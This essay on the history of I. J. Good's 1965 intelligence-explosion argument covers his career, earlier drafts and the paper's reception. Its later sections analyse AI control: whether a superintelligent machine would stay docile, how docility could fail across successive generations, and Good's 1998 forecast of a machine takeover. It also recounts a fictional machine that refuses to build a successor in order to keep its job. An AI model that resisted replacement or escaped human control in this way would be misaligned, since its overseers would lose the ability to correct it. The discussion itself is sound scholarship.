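# I. J. Good's 1965 argument about the ultraintelligent machine and its delayed reception

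## I. J. Good and the paper of 1965

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good described an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far outdo every human being at every kind of intellectual work. He argued that since designing machines is one kind of intellectual work, such a machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided the machine was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

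In the decades after Good's 1965 paper, the people building AI programs seem to have written little about his argument. The passage is now among the most quoted in the debate over advanced AI. In an extract on Gizmodo, the author James Barrat calls it a proof and says that discussions of the subject rarely leave it out. What happened to it in between is disputed.

### Good's career

Good was born Isidore Jacob Gudak in London on 9 December 1916, the son of a watchmaker who had left Russian-ruled Poland at seventeen. *Irving John Good*, a biography in the MacTutor history of mathematics archive, says that when he was nearly ten and in bed with diphtheria, he worked out the square root of 2 to a dozen decimal places and then proved for himself that no fraction equals it. In the curriculum vitae on file at Virginia Tech (2004), Good admits that he cannot legally prove this story, though he can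 defend it. He took a Cambridge doctorate in mathematics in 1941 and went straight to Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. There he served as main statistician under the mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing, then under the chess champion Hugh Alexander, and finally under the topologist Max Newman.

Much of the work in Turing's section came down to choosing between hypotheses about the settings of the German navy's Enigma cipher machine, on scraps of evidence that arrived one at a time. Turing's method gave each scrap a score. If H is a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence, the Bayes factor is the ratio P(E | H) / P(E | not H), which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The logarithm of that ratio is the weight of evidence, and it obeys a simple sum:

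log odds of H after E = log odds of H before E + weight of evidence

The codebreakers could therefore keep a running total on paper. They counted in decibans (ten times the logarithm to base ten) and wrote each score to one decimal place. In *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks 1996), Good said he suggested counting in half-decibans instead. Most scores then became single digits, the rounding lost very little information, and he thought the change must have saved half the time.

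Bayesian reasoning treats a probability as a degree of belief that is revised in light of evidence. Good defended it in his 1950 book *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, when few statisticians accepted it. According to Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009), the rival frequentist methods, which tie probability to how often things happen over many trials, stayed dominant until the early 1990s. Good was therefore used to holding a minority position for a long time.

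After the war he followed Newman to Manchester University, which was building one of the first electronic computers. The Guardian's *Irving John "Jack" Good* dates the move to 1947, but his own curriculum vitae and the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* put him there from 1945 to 1948. He then spent eleven years at GCHQ, the successor to Bletchley Park, and three at the Admiralty Research Laboratory. From 1962 to 1964 he was a consultant to the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) in the United States. He then held a joint fellowship at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, whose computer was for a few months the fastest in the world. In July 1967 he moved to Virginia Tech as a professor of statistics and stayed until he retired in 1994. He died in 2009, aged 92.

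Two details of Good's career matter for what became of his argument. His wartime work remained secret until 1974, so readers in 1965 could not have known that he had helped specify Colossus, the electronic codebreaking computer at Bletchley Park, and had worked out more than half of the theory for its use. He was also involved in British AI. His curriculum vitae lists a place on the founding steering committee of Artificial Intelligence and the Simulation of Behaviour in 1965, and an evaluation of Edinburgh's Department of Machine Intelligence for the Science Research Council in 1967.

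### The paper

The paper is based on two talks. Good gave one in October 1962 at a conference on biocommunications in Los Angeles, and the other in January 1963 in the artificial intelligence sessions of a meeting of the IEEE, the professional body of electrical engineers. He finished a first draft in April 1963 and a slightly amended version in May 1964. The title page lists him at Oxford and the Atlas laboratory, but he probably wrote most of the paper at IDA, since the dates match his time there and he thanks an IDA typist for her "arduous task".

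Academic Press published the paper on pages 31 to 88 of the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*, a series edited by Franz Alt and Morris Rubinoff. BibBase and Virginia Tech's 2005 reissue give the paper's year as 1965, while another catalogue dates the volume to 1966. References to "Good 1965" and "Good 1966" are to the same text. The editors regarded the application of computers to something like human thinking as one of the most active frontiers of their field, so the paper was not out of place in the volume.

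Good's famous passage on the intelligence explosion is a single paragraph in the section on ultraintelligent machines and their value, which follows the introduction and runs from page 33 to page 37. He then takes up communication, the representation of meaning, recall and information retrieval, cell assemblies, an "assembly theory" of meaning and the economy of meaning. These subjects fill about forty pages, half of them on cell assemblies. The paper ends with conclusions, a mathematical appendix and the references.

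Those forty pages mostly concern the brain. In a book of 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that repeated joint activity binds neurons together into a "cell assembly", whose firing is the physical side of a thought. Good added smaller units, subassemblies, which several assemblies can have in common, and a central control. He used them to explain how people remember. Recall, he thought, works like a search in a library where the reader supplies index terms. If D is a memory and W the clues that someone has to hand, then

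log P(D | W) = log P(D) + I(D : W)

where I(D : W) is the information that the clues give about the memory. This is close kin to the Bletchley sum: a starting value plus a term for the evidence. In the brain, Good suggested, the overlap in subassemblies between the clue and the memory might stand for part of that second term.

Good's account of meaning rests on an argument about storage. If each proposition could be stated in a hundred ways, a brain that stored wordings would need a hundred entries for each proposition, while a brain that stored meanings would need one. The brain that stored wordings would also need 10,000 links to associate two propositions, because every wording of one would have to connect to every wording of the other. Good admitted that the hundred was a pure guess. He inferred that an ultraintelligent machine, like a person, would have to operate with meanings, which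 is why the paper spends so long on semantics. A reader with no interest in theories of recall might well have stopped before the conclusions, where Good mentions the intelligence explosion again in one sentence.

### Computers and AI around 1963

The machines of the day showed little sign of what Good had in mind. In his 1961 survey of the field, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote that a visitor looking for intelligent machines would find only a few. Some, he said, proved mathematical theorems "of rather undistinguished character", some played games and occasionally beat their designers, and some could tell hand-printed letters apart. The basic obstacle was the number of possibilities. A program can in principle solve a well-defined problem by trying them all, but Minsky estimated that a full search would involve about 10^40 move choices in draughts and about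 10^120 in chess. No foreseeable hardware could get through that many, so programs needed ways to search less. Minsky thought an era strongly influenced, and possibly dominated, by problem-solving machines was near, but he said it was not his purpose to guess at the future.

The best-known success was a draughts program by Arthur Samuel of IBM. It looked as many moves ahead as it could and judged the positions it reached. It also recorded positions from earlier games and whether each had led to a win or a loss, and used this record in choosing later moves. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* recounts that in 1962, after thousands of games against itself, the program beat Robert Nealey, a self-described draughts master. It had drawn publicity well before that win. When it appeared on television in 1956, IBM's president predicted that the company's share price would rise fifteen points,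 and it did, according to a history quoted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. The Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* records that by 1962 a chess program by a group of MIT students could beat amateurs.

Good placed his own hopes in a different kind of system, the artificial neural network, which consists of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Each unit multiplies each incoming signal by the strength, or weight, of its connection, adds the results, and sends out a signal if the total passes a threshold. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's output is right often enough, without anyone writing rules for the task.

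The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had built the most famous early example, the perceptron. Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network* describes the prototype, which Rosenblatt simulated on a five-ton IBM computer. A scanner with a 20 by 20 grid of photocells turned a white card with one black dot into 400 values, each 0 or 1. The program gave each value a weight and adjusted the weights as it processed more cards, until it could identify which side the dot was on. According to Lehigh University's *Principles of Neurodynamics*, a purpose-built machine, the Mark I Perceptron, later classified images.

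Good knew this work at first hand because he had carried out the first evaluation of the perceptron for IBM in 1958 or 1959. Minsky was doubtful about the perceptron. He argued that networks with simple, randomly made connections could probably never learn to recognise a class as basic as figures made of two separate parts. They could weigh the evidence from each feature of an image, but could not extract information from how the features combined.

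Good proposed a machine far larger than anything Rosenblatt had built, and he worked out a learning rule for it. Each artificial connection would have a fixed set of possible strengths. It would have a small chance of moving up one step after successful use, and a small chance of moving down after long disuse. The chances had to be small, or the strengths would change too fast for the machine to be useful. By Good's figures, the human cortex had about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, while the perceptron had 400 inputs. He still thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

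### Intelligence explosion, superintelligence, singularity

Good's term "intelligence explosion" is still used for a runaway rise in machine intelligence, in which each generation of machines designs a more capable one. "Superintelligent", meaning far above the human level in intelligence, has mostly replaced his word "ultraintelligent". Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, traces the idea of an artificial superintelligence back at least to Good's machine and to a warning that Turing gave in 1951. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in all intellectual activities, so a program that beats everybody at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify.

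The mathematician John von Neumann used the word "singularity" in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam later reported. He meant a point, brought on by ever faster technological progress, beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the word its present sense. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) centers on the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which people could no longer predict events. This idea differs from the intelligence explosion, though many writers now treat the two as the same. The explosion is a process by which machines might improve, while Vinge's singularity is the point beyond which people cannot foresee events, which they might reach without an intelligence explosion.

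### The dispute over the paper's reception

Good told Banks that an idea often goes unnoticed for decades until somebody rediscovers it, by which time the originator's influence has died out. He was talking about his work in statistics, but the remark also fits a common view of the 1965 paper, that AI researchers ignored its argument for decades and it became important only when a later generation took it up. Researchers who study citations call it delayed recognition when a publication collects few citations for many years and then a great many.

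The opposing view is that the argument kept circulating outside AI research all along, so anyone who reads only the technical literature will miss most of its history.

One defence of the researchers' silence is that they had no way to test a claim about machines that surpass every human mind. Their best programs had only recently begun to play draughts, and Good's paragraph contained no guidance on what to build next. If so, they may have known the argument well and had good reason not to discuss it.

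## What Good argued, and how he came to it

Good made the whole argument in three sentences. He offered the least reasoning for the intelligence explosion, the step the argument is named after.

### The argument step by step

Good began by defining an ultraintelligent machine. Because this was only a definition, it did not show that such a machine was possible. The rest of the argument is about what would happen if somebody built one.

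Good defined the machine as better than people at all intellectual activities, so he did not have to ask whether it would be better at designing machines. He only had to add that designing machines is an intellectual activity. This is the one factual premise he stated, and it is hard to dispute. But it leaves out part of what a new computer requires, because somebody also has to make the parts, assemble them and test the result.

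Good inferred from the definition and the premise that the machine "could design even better machines". Strictly, it follows only that the machine could design better machines than any person could. Concluding that it could design a machine better than itself requires another step, which Good left to the reader. People would have designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and since it is a far better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their design. That step is reasonable, but it fails if the first machine is already close to the best that anyone could build.

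Good did not argue for the intelligence explosion itself, but wrote that there would "unquestionably" be one. An explosion requires each machine to design a better one, and the gains to stay large. Nothing in Good's paragraph rules out the possibility that the gains shrink. If each gain were half the size of the one before, the machines would never stop improving, but the total gain would never reach twice the first one.

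Good's conclusion about the last invention does not depend on the explosion, although he introduces it with "Thus". A machine that far surpasses every inventor makes human invention unnecessary even if it never designs a successor. The explosion affects how far and how fast things go afterwards. Good wrote only that people *need* not invent anything more, provided the machine is docile.

Good considered one way the chain might break. In a science fiction story he mentions, a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. This relaxes the argument slightly, because the explosion no longer needs a series of separate machines.

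Good gave three references for the explosion, all to his own earlier writing: a 1951 book review, a 1959 IBM report and a 1962 book chapter. They explain more about how an explosion might start, but they don't prove that one must.

### The versions of 1951, 1959 and 1962

Good (1951), in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, reviewed *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, a book by the physicist Douglas Hartree that grew out of lectures at the University of Illinois. After discussing the chapters on calculating machines, Good turned to a question that Hartree had called "exciting", whether machines would ever think for themselves. By this Hartree meant handling symbols in a way that was useful but that nobody could predict. Good thought that if future machines could do it, machines designed before 1948 presumably could too, however inconveniently, because they only needed the right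 program. Random numbers in the machine's store would make the results unpredictable.

A machine that was nearly human, or perhaps superhuman, could then become "a modern oracle". Good guessed that a machine would probably overtake people intellectually once it could do its own programming. He dropped the subject in the next sentence, saying that this kind of speculation did not suit such a matter-of-fact book. He did not describe an intelligence explosion or ask what the machine would do after overtaking people. In the review, the machine passes the human level by doing its own programming, whereas in the 1965 paper it is already far past that level when it starts designing machines.

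The intelligence explosion first appears in a lecture Good gave at IBM in December 1958. Much of the lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), is about Rosenblatt's perceptron, and Good was fairly critical. He wrote that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems and that nobody, as far as Good knew, had properly reported the experiments. His list of Rosenblatt's contributions began with the choice of a good name, which had brought publicity and a grant.

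Good also defined learning in a way that bears on the intelligence explosion. An organisation with an aim learns if it changes its procedure in the light of experience and the changes tend to improve it. The method for making those changes is also a procedure, so the organisation can improve that too, then the method for improving the method, and so on. A machine could in this way get better at learning. Good was writing about learning inside one machine, and he did not connect the point to the design of new ones.

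Good argued at the end of the lecture that once people had built a good enough machine, for perhaps $100 million, they could have it design a better one, and an explosion would "clearly" occur. The machines would take over every problem of science and technology, and nobody would have to work. He said the outcome could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled things.

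His last paragraph makes an argument about timing that the famous 1965 passage lacks. Good thought it probable that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a critical size. If so, there would be very little time between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore especially valued attempts to simulate intelligence with ordinary computers, because they would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. This is a reason to expect a sudden change, but it depends on there being a critical size, for which he offered no evidence.

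By 1962 Good had also proposed a way to build the machine. His chapter *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* appeared in *The Scientist Speculates* (1962), an anthology of "partly-baked ideas" that he edited, with Minsky as one of three consultants. He reasoned from evolution. It took billions of years to produce a human baby, and only about a million of those years were spent in human form. He inferred that most of the difficulty lies in getting as far as a small lizard, "totally unable to play draughts". Anyone who could build a machine with a lizard's latent intelligence could probably build one with a baby's, at many times the expense. One with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton or better would cost only a small percentage more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

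The 1962 argument is much more detailed than the 1965 paragraph about how an explosion would begin, and it requires a less capable machine. The designer in 1962 is about as gifted as the best human scientist, while the 1965 definition requires a machine that far surpasses every scientist. The 1962 argument is weak where it uses evolutionary time to measure how hard something is to engineer. Good himself had called natural evolution extremely wasteful and blind in the IBM lecture, to show that engineers might work faster.

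Good also changed what would explode between 1962 and 1965. In 1962 it was science, and a note defined "explosive" as far faster than had ever happened before in any science. Medicine, for instance, would make giant strides every month. Historians could in principle check such a claim against past rates of discovery. Good gave no comparable measure for the "intelligence explosion" of 1965.

Good admitted in the same chapter that there might be a ceiling on machine intelligence. Machines would then still be extremely useful for finding information, and they would quickly translate languages and write music and poetry, but most of the results would seem uninspired compared with the work of gifted people. The main hope for an explosive development would then be specially bred men and women. In a note, Good raised the possibility that a brain above a certain size cannot be organised, just as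 a business can grow too large to run. He found other explanations of why people are not cleverer more convincing, and thought it more likely than not that there was no ceiling.

Good had doubts about whether anyone could build the machine, but none about what would happen next. He wrote "clearly" in 1959, changed it to "unquestionably" by 1962, and kept that word in 1965. His associate editor was less sure, and added a bracketed note at the end of the chapter. Some problems, the editor wrote, might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them. The editor's example was psychical research, where decades of work by able scientists had decided nothing. The example is unfortunate, but the objection is serious, because some sciences may be held back by something other than a lack of intelligence.

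### Von Neumann, Turing and Campbell

Parts of the idea were older than Good's work. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early arguments posted on the forum LessWrong, starts with the novelist Samuel Butler, who warned in 1863 that machines would become the superior race. It also lists John W. Campbell's 1932 science fiction story *The Last Evolution*, in which thinking machines create minds superior to their own.

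Von Neumann came closest to anticipating Good's argument. As *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains, he wanted to know why living things can reproduce and still seem to grow more complex without limit, when a factory has to be more complicated than whatever it makes. In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, he argued that automata below a critical size can only produce simpler automata, but that above this size the process can "become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and more capable than itself.

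Good's IBM lecture contains both "critical size" and "explosion", terms he may have taken from von Neumann. He cannot have found them in the printed version of von Neumann's Illinois lectures, which came out only in 1966, in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. A more likely source is a 1948 talk, printed in 1951 according to the bibliography of *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, in which von Neumann said that automata above a certain level of complication could reproduce themselves or "even construct higher entities". But that passage does not mention an explosion. Good may have heard about the Illinois lectures, or both men may have had nuclear chain reactions in mind.

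In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) had already predicted that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. He gave the talk on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme made in Manchester whose regular panel included Max Newman, Good's former chief. Turing described machines that improved by learning, but the parts of the talk that lukeprog quotes do not describe machines designing their successors.

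Good added the idea that intelligence is both the thing that improves and the thing that does the improving. Von Neumann's automata grow in complexity, and the threshold they have to cross concerns what it takes to build a copy or something better than a copy, not being cleverer than people. Good set the threshold at the ability of human designers, so a machine that crosses it can take over from them. Campbell had imagined machines creating their superiors, but he was writing a story and did not need to explain why they could. Good's explanation was that designing machines is itself intellectual work.

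### The machine he expected

The argument does not depend on how the first ultraintelligent machine works. Good declined to guess about later models, since ultraintelligent machines would be designing them, but he had definite ideas about the first.

Good's ultraintelligent machine would be a neural network that did an enormous number of things at once. He expected electronic parts to run perhaps a million times as fast as neurons, so one part could, at best, do the work of a million neurons. He put the number of neurons in the cortex at five billion. Matching the cortex would then take 5,000 parts running in parallel, or several million if the machine had to deal separately with each neuron's thousands of connections. Good guessed that only a machine with millions of units working in parallel, which he called "ultraparallel", could match the brain at recall.

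Good was not certain of this. He thought the brain must compensate for unreliable neurons partly through redundancy. A machine made of reliable parts might need far fewer operations, so an ordinary design was "just possible".

He proposed connecting the units by giving many of them a tiny short-range radio transmitter and receiver. Two neighbouring units would be connected if they were tuned to the same frequency or close to it. The accuracy of the tuning would represent the strength of the connection, and a reward would improve the tuning. In the IBM lecture he had also argued for leaving much of the initial wiring to chance. He reasoned that a large enough random network already contains every smaller network anyone will need, so the designers do not have to work out in advance which ones those are. Good concluded that people might copy the structure of the brain without understanding it.

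The machine would start out ignorant, and people would teach it much as they teach a child. In the 1962 chapter, the teacher begins with demonstrations, rewards and punishments, and later also talks to the machine. Good added in 1965 that a machine that was partly a robot would be easier to educate, because a robot's activities are concrete. The machine might even need periods of rest or sleep to replay and consolidate the day's most interesting activity.

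Good considered language very important, because the instructor had to be able to teach the machine quickly, and later the machine would have to teach the instructor. He also suspected that natural language, or something like it, was essential to scientific imagination, more so than formal logic. He was not worried about storage. He reckoned that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and a computer of 1964 could already hold that many, though it could not find the right one as people do.

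The network would be attached to an ordinary electronic computer, for work that people knew how to reduce to rules, and to a large, fairly slow store of information. These would add little to the total cost. In 1959 Good had compared the division of labour between the computer and the network to that between the conscious and the unconscious mind.

This design leaves a gap in the argument. If people can build the first machine without understanding intelligence, the machine may not learn much about building a better one from knowing how it was built. The 1962 plan was to teach the machine its own construction. But a trained network's cleverness comes partly from its training, and its successor would also have to be trained. The speed of any explosion depends on how long that training would take, which the chapter does not estimate.

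### What the machine would cost and what it would be worth

In August 1962 the British physicist B. V. Bowden said on television that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. A speaker at the IEEE meetings where Good gave one of his talks made a similar remark. Good took these remarks as a sign that very intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion.

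Good agreed with Bowden that a machine with ordinary abilities would be a waste of money. But if people could build one, he thought it "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. Bowden had compared the machine with a person who does the same work for less, and no person could do the work of an ultraintelligent machine. This reply depends on the doubled price, which Good did not derive from anything in the passage. He came closest to giving a reason in the 1962 chapter, where a baby Newton costs only a small percentage more than an ordinary baby. But that comparison stops at a genius, and ultraintelligence is supposed to begin far above one.

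His estimates of the cost rose quickly, from $100 million in 1959 to about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten, in 1962. Muehlhauser (2016), a study of old AI forecasts, quotes the 1962 figure as 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars. In 1965 Good allowed $10 for each artificial neuron and estimated that simulating a whole brain would cost $100 billion.

He needed something to set against this, and he found it in the work of an economist. C. F. Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes, the most influential economist of the century, had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. Good turned Keynes into a unit of money. An ultraintelligent machine would be worth far more than one Keynes, and since it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, he thought a million of them, a "megakeynes", might not be extravagant. He doubted that anyone would put up more than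 a thousandth of a Keynes. The sum goes like this:

1 keynes = 10^11 pounds

1 megakeynes = 10^6 × 10^11 = 10^17 pounds

1 millikeynes = 10^-3 × 10^11 = 10^8 pounds

break-even chance of success = 10^8 / 10^17 = 10^-9

If the prize is worth 10^17 pounds, spending 10^8 pounds on it pays on average as long as the chance of success is better than one in a billion. Good stated a chance that would justify the spending, but the online transcription of his paper garbles it as "108", next to a note to check the superscript. A probability can't be as large as 10^8, so he most likely wrote 10^-8 and the transcription lost the minus sign. A chance of 10^-8 is ten times the break-even figure.

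The millikeynes, a hundred million pounds, would not have paid for the simulated brain. It was about $280 million at the exchange rate of the time, less than a three-hundredth of what Good thought the neurons would cost. He joked that even that might be hard to raise without building the machine first. In practice, he hoped people and computers would work closely together, as a chess player might with a program that did the routine calculation. He expected that what such partnerships achieved by about 1980 would attract large grants for the rest of the work.

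The megakeynes is a rough figure, because Carter's value for Keynes was itself a guess and the factor of a million was arbitrary. But even if it were a thousand times too high, the break-even chance would still be only one in a million, so the conclusion would change little. The calculation is far more sensitive to the sign of the machine's value, which Good said in passing was uncertain.

Suppose a bad outcome would lose a megakeynes, as much as a good one would gain, and let q be the chance that a working machine turns out well. The machine is then worth q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 megakeynes on average. If q is 0.6, it is worth a fifth of a megakeynes, and the break-even chance of building it rises from one in a billion to five in a billion, which hardly matters. But if q is 0.5, the machine is worth nothing on average, and no chance of building it justifies spending anything. Good did not estimate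 q or include in his calculation the possibility that the machine's value could be negative.

### Survival and the uncertain sign

All this makes it harder to understand why Good opened the paper by stating that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". Three pages later, he was unsure whether the machine would be good or bad for people. His opening claim and his uncertainty are compatible only if people are in serious danger without the machine, which would make building it a reasonable gamble.

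Good did not spell out the danger, but he wrote that the machines would create social problems and might be able to solve them, along with the problems "created by microbes and men", which suggests disease and war. The 1962 chapter is more explicit about politics. In it, Good imagined that America and Russia would build the first two machines, which would meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and presumably decide to join into one. He called this a possible route to world government. He wanted a single machine sooner or later, under United Nations control, because several machines might come into conflict.

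Good also warned that the human race might become redundant. He asked whether a machine could feel pain, particularly one with chemical neurons, and whether it would be right to dismantle an ultraintelligent machine once it was obsolete. He knew that some readers would find all this fanciful, but wrote that it seemed "very real and urgent" to him. He thought people would fear and respect the machines, and perhaps even love them.

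## The condition that the machine be docile

Good attached one condition to his conclusion about the last invention, which was that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He stated this in a sixteen-word clause at the end of a sentence, did not explain what docility would involve, and turned immediately to the subject of science fiction.

### What the condition limits

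Good applies the condition that the machine be docile to his claim that it would be the last invention people need to make. He puts no condition on the preceding sentence, which predicts the intelligence explosion. Under Good's argument, a disobedient machine would therefore still design better machines and people would still fall far behind, but the conclusion that they need invent nothing more would fail.

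If the machine were not docile, Good's claim that it would be the last invention people need to make would fail, because the machine could be the best inventor in the world and still invent nothing for people. It might keep its inventions to itself or use them for its own purposes. People would also badly need one more invention, a way to control the machine, and they would have to devise it against an opponent that by definition far surpasses them at inventing.

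The machine's motives matter a little to the intelligence explosion, because a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, as one does in Good's story. In 1962 Good had answered that people could get round this by "permitting the machine to improve itself", for example by becoming larger. In the 1965 version the machine improves itself "out of all recognition" without anyone's permission. The explosion can go ahead in both versions, but people still decide whether the machine grows only in the first.

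### The apparent circle

Taken literally, the condition looks circular. People ask the machine how to control it because they can't work it out themselves. But its answer is useful only if the machine is already honest and willing to help, which is most of what people wanted from control.

People can sometimes check an answer they could never have found. A mathematician can follow a proof that took someone else years to discover, without relying on that person's honesty. Advice about controlling a machine probably can't be checked entirely in this way, so the circularity in Good's condition still matters. The main question is whether a very capable machine will stay obedient once it could get away with disobeying, and the only conclusive test is to put it in that position.

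A more charitable reading removes the circularity. Good wrote of how to *keep* the machine under control, which suggests that it is under control to begin with. A docile machine might become less so as it improves itself, or it might design a successor that is not docile at all. While it is still cooperative, it could help people prevent this. People would then be using the cooperation of one machine to secure the next. The philosopher David Chalmers recommends something similar in *The Singularity* (2010). He advises people to do their best to give the first machines beyond the human level the right values, and then to let those machines work out how to pass the values on.

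On this reading, docility has to survive a long series of handovers. Suppose that each machine has a probability p of producing a successor as cooperative as itself. The probability that cooperation survives n generations is then

P(n) = p^n

If cooperation survives each generation of the explosion with a probability of 0.99, it survives ten generations with a probability of about 0.90, but a hundred with a probability of only about 0.37. The risk of failure need not stay constant, though. If it starts at one in twenty and halves with each generation, the total risk stays below one in ten, however many generations follow. The charitable reading therefore works only if machines get better at securing their successors faster than the successors get harder to secure, and Good offered no reason to expect this.

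Chalmers describes ways the series might break. In a crisis, a machine might have to build a powerful successor at once, with no time to get its values right. Or a change might have consequences that the machine did not foresee. He suggests slowing the process by giving the first machines a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people can study each generation before they allow the next. This would deliberately create Good's selfish machine, and Good's reply applies here too. A machine that refuses to build a successor may still improve itself, so the aversion would have to cover self-improvement as well.

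### Good on control, 1959 to 1998

Good had thought about control before he wrote the clause. In the IBM lecture, printed in 1959, he warned about extermination and wrote, as a remedy, that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", in a passage that lukeprog quotes. He did not explain there how to give a machine an aim.

In the 1962 chapter, Good wrote that machines could make useful political and economic suggestions if they were "properly 'motivated'". He expected the objection that a machine has no motives because it feels neither pleasure nor pain. He answered that a homing missile behaves as if it had a motive, and that perhaps machines could feel. The first answer is good enough where control is concerned, since what matters is how the machine behaves, but a homing missile will also pursue the wrong target if somebody aims it badly.

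For most of that chapter, Good worried more about whether people would listen to machines than about whether machines would obey people. He thought people would listen if the suggestions were sensible and the machines came in impressive boxes that gave them status. He expected cheap robots to take orders from people, but their "brains" would probably be inside the main machines, so the robots would be only as obedient as those machines. In his plan for a single oracle under the United Nations, he specified who should control the machine and assumed that it could be controlled.

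Good was more cautious by the end of the decade. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) emphasised the machine's dangers as well as its promise, and proposed an association to deal with the dangers. Good argued that being ready to cut off the power would not be enough against a machine cleverer than its operators, so people had to keep an eye on its motivation, "if possible". This goes beyond the 1965 clause, which treats docility as a condition that the machine either meets or does not, rather than something people have to keep checking.

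In the same article, Good considered what would be lost if control failed completely. He wrote that if machines that were not conscious replaced people, their society might carry on in complex and interesting ways but would be pointless, because nobody would be there to take an interest. He gave such a world a value of zero, above many past human societies in which a few lived in luxury and most in misery, because he thought the value of those societies had been negative. Anyone who thinks human extinction is far worse than zero would need much better evidence of docility than Good did before taking the risk.

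In 1982 Good returned to the idea of asking the machine. Philosophers had worked for 2,500 years without coming close to solving their problems, and he wondered whether people had to solve them before designing an ethical machine. He wrote that one approach that "cannot be ruled out" was to build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it. This has the same structure as the 1965 clause, but the answer would be harder to check. People could at least test a method of control on a weaker machine. If a machine gave them a surprising answer about ethics, they would have to decide whether it had understood something they had missed or was wrong, even though they had asked it because they could not settle such questions themselves.

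His last known statement on the matter is gloomier. The IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998 and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. Barrat prints part of it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, from a copy that Good's former assistant Leslie Pendleton gave him. Good recalled the opening sentence of the 1965 paper, that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He wrote that those were his words during the Cold War, and that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that people were lemmings.

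Pendleton remembered this as a change of mind about the intelligence explosion. In the printed lines, Good changed his mind about how it would end but did not withdraw the prediction that it would happen. He also gave a new reason for pessimism. The 1965 clause is about the character of one machine, while the 1998 note is about countries racing each other. Such a race might go badly even if somebody knew how to build a docile machine, because those who took the trouble to do so might come second. In 1962 he had imagined the American and Russian machines meeting at a summit and merging, but in 1998 he expected competition to prevail.

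### How the clause gets lost

Good was the first person to leave out the condition. In the conclusions of his 1965 paper, he repeats that the machine will be "the last invention that man need make" because it will lead to an intelligence explosion, but he doesn't mention docility. The explosion alone can't support this conclusion, since people would still need to invent a great deal if the machines were disobedient.

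Later writers cut the famous paragraph at the same point. Chalmers ends the quotation at "need ever make" with a full stop and no ellipsis to show that Good's sentence continues, as does Walsh (2016) in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. Vinge had quoted the paragraph in full in 1993, followed by the sentence from the conclusions, so his readers can see Good's claim both with and without the condition.

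Barrat complains that two of Good's ideas almost always get left out: the opening sentence about survival and the second half of the sentence about the last invention. He gives no count to support "almost always". He is right that the second half of that sentence shows Good knew the machine might be dangerous, and that Good expected people to need the machine's help to control it.

The importance of the cut depends on how a writer uses the passage. Walsh, an AI researcher, argues that runaway growth in machine intelligence may never happen, and the clause has no bearing on that. The cut matters more in Chalmers's article, which later discusses at length how people might constrain such machines. His readers could easily conclude that Good predicted the explosion but missed the problem of control. The cut also makes Good's conditional promise unconditional, and because the quotation ends with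 a full stop, readers have no reason to look up the rest.

Good raised the problem of control in 1965 but did not work on it, so the clause does not make him a theorist of control. The 1970 article is better evidence that he took the problem seriously. Readers who know the clause can still take him for an optimist. Barrat knew it well, yet he writes that Good thought of smarter-than-human machines as an "inescapable and beneficial milestone". He says that he had always classed Good with optimists such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, until he read the 1998 note.

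### Tools and rabbits

Vinge included the condition when he quoted Good, but then rejected it. He wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He argued that people could no more use an ultraintelligent machine as a tool than rabbits or chimpanzees can use people.

In the comparison with rabbits, people are so much cleverer that rabbits have no say in what people do, and the machine would be as far above people. But rabbits did not make people, and the evolution that shaped human motives did not favour ancestors who served rabbits. The makers of a machine can decide what to program into it or reward it for, so it need not have the motives of an evolved mind, such as a dislike of taking orders. Chalmers similarly writes that systems that evolved by maximising their own reproduction are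 not especially likely to defer to another species, whereas a programmer who writes a machine's goals directly can in effect control its values.

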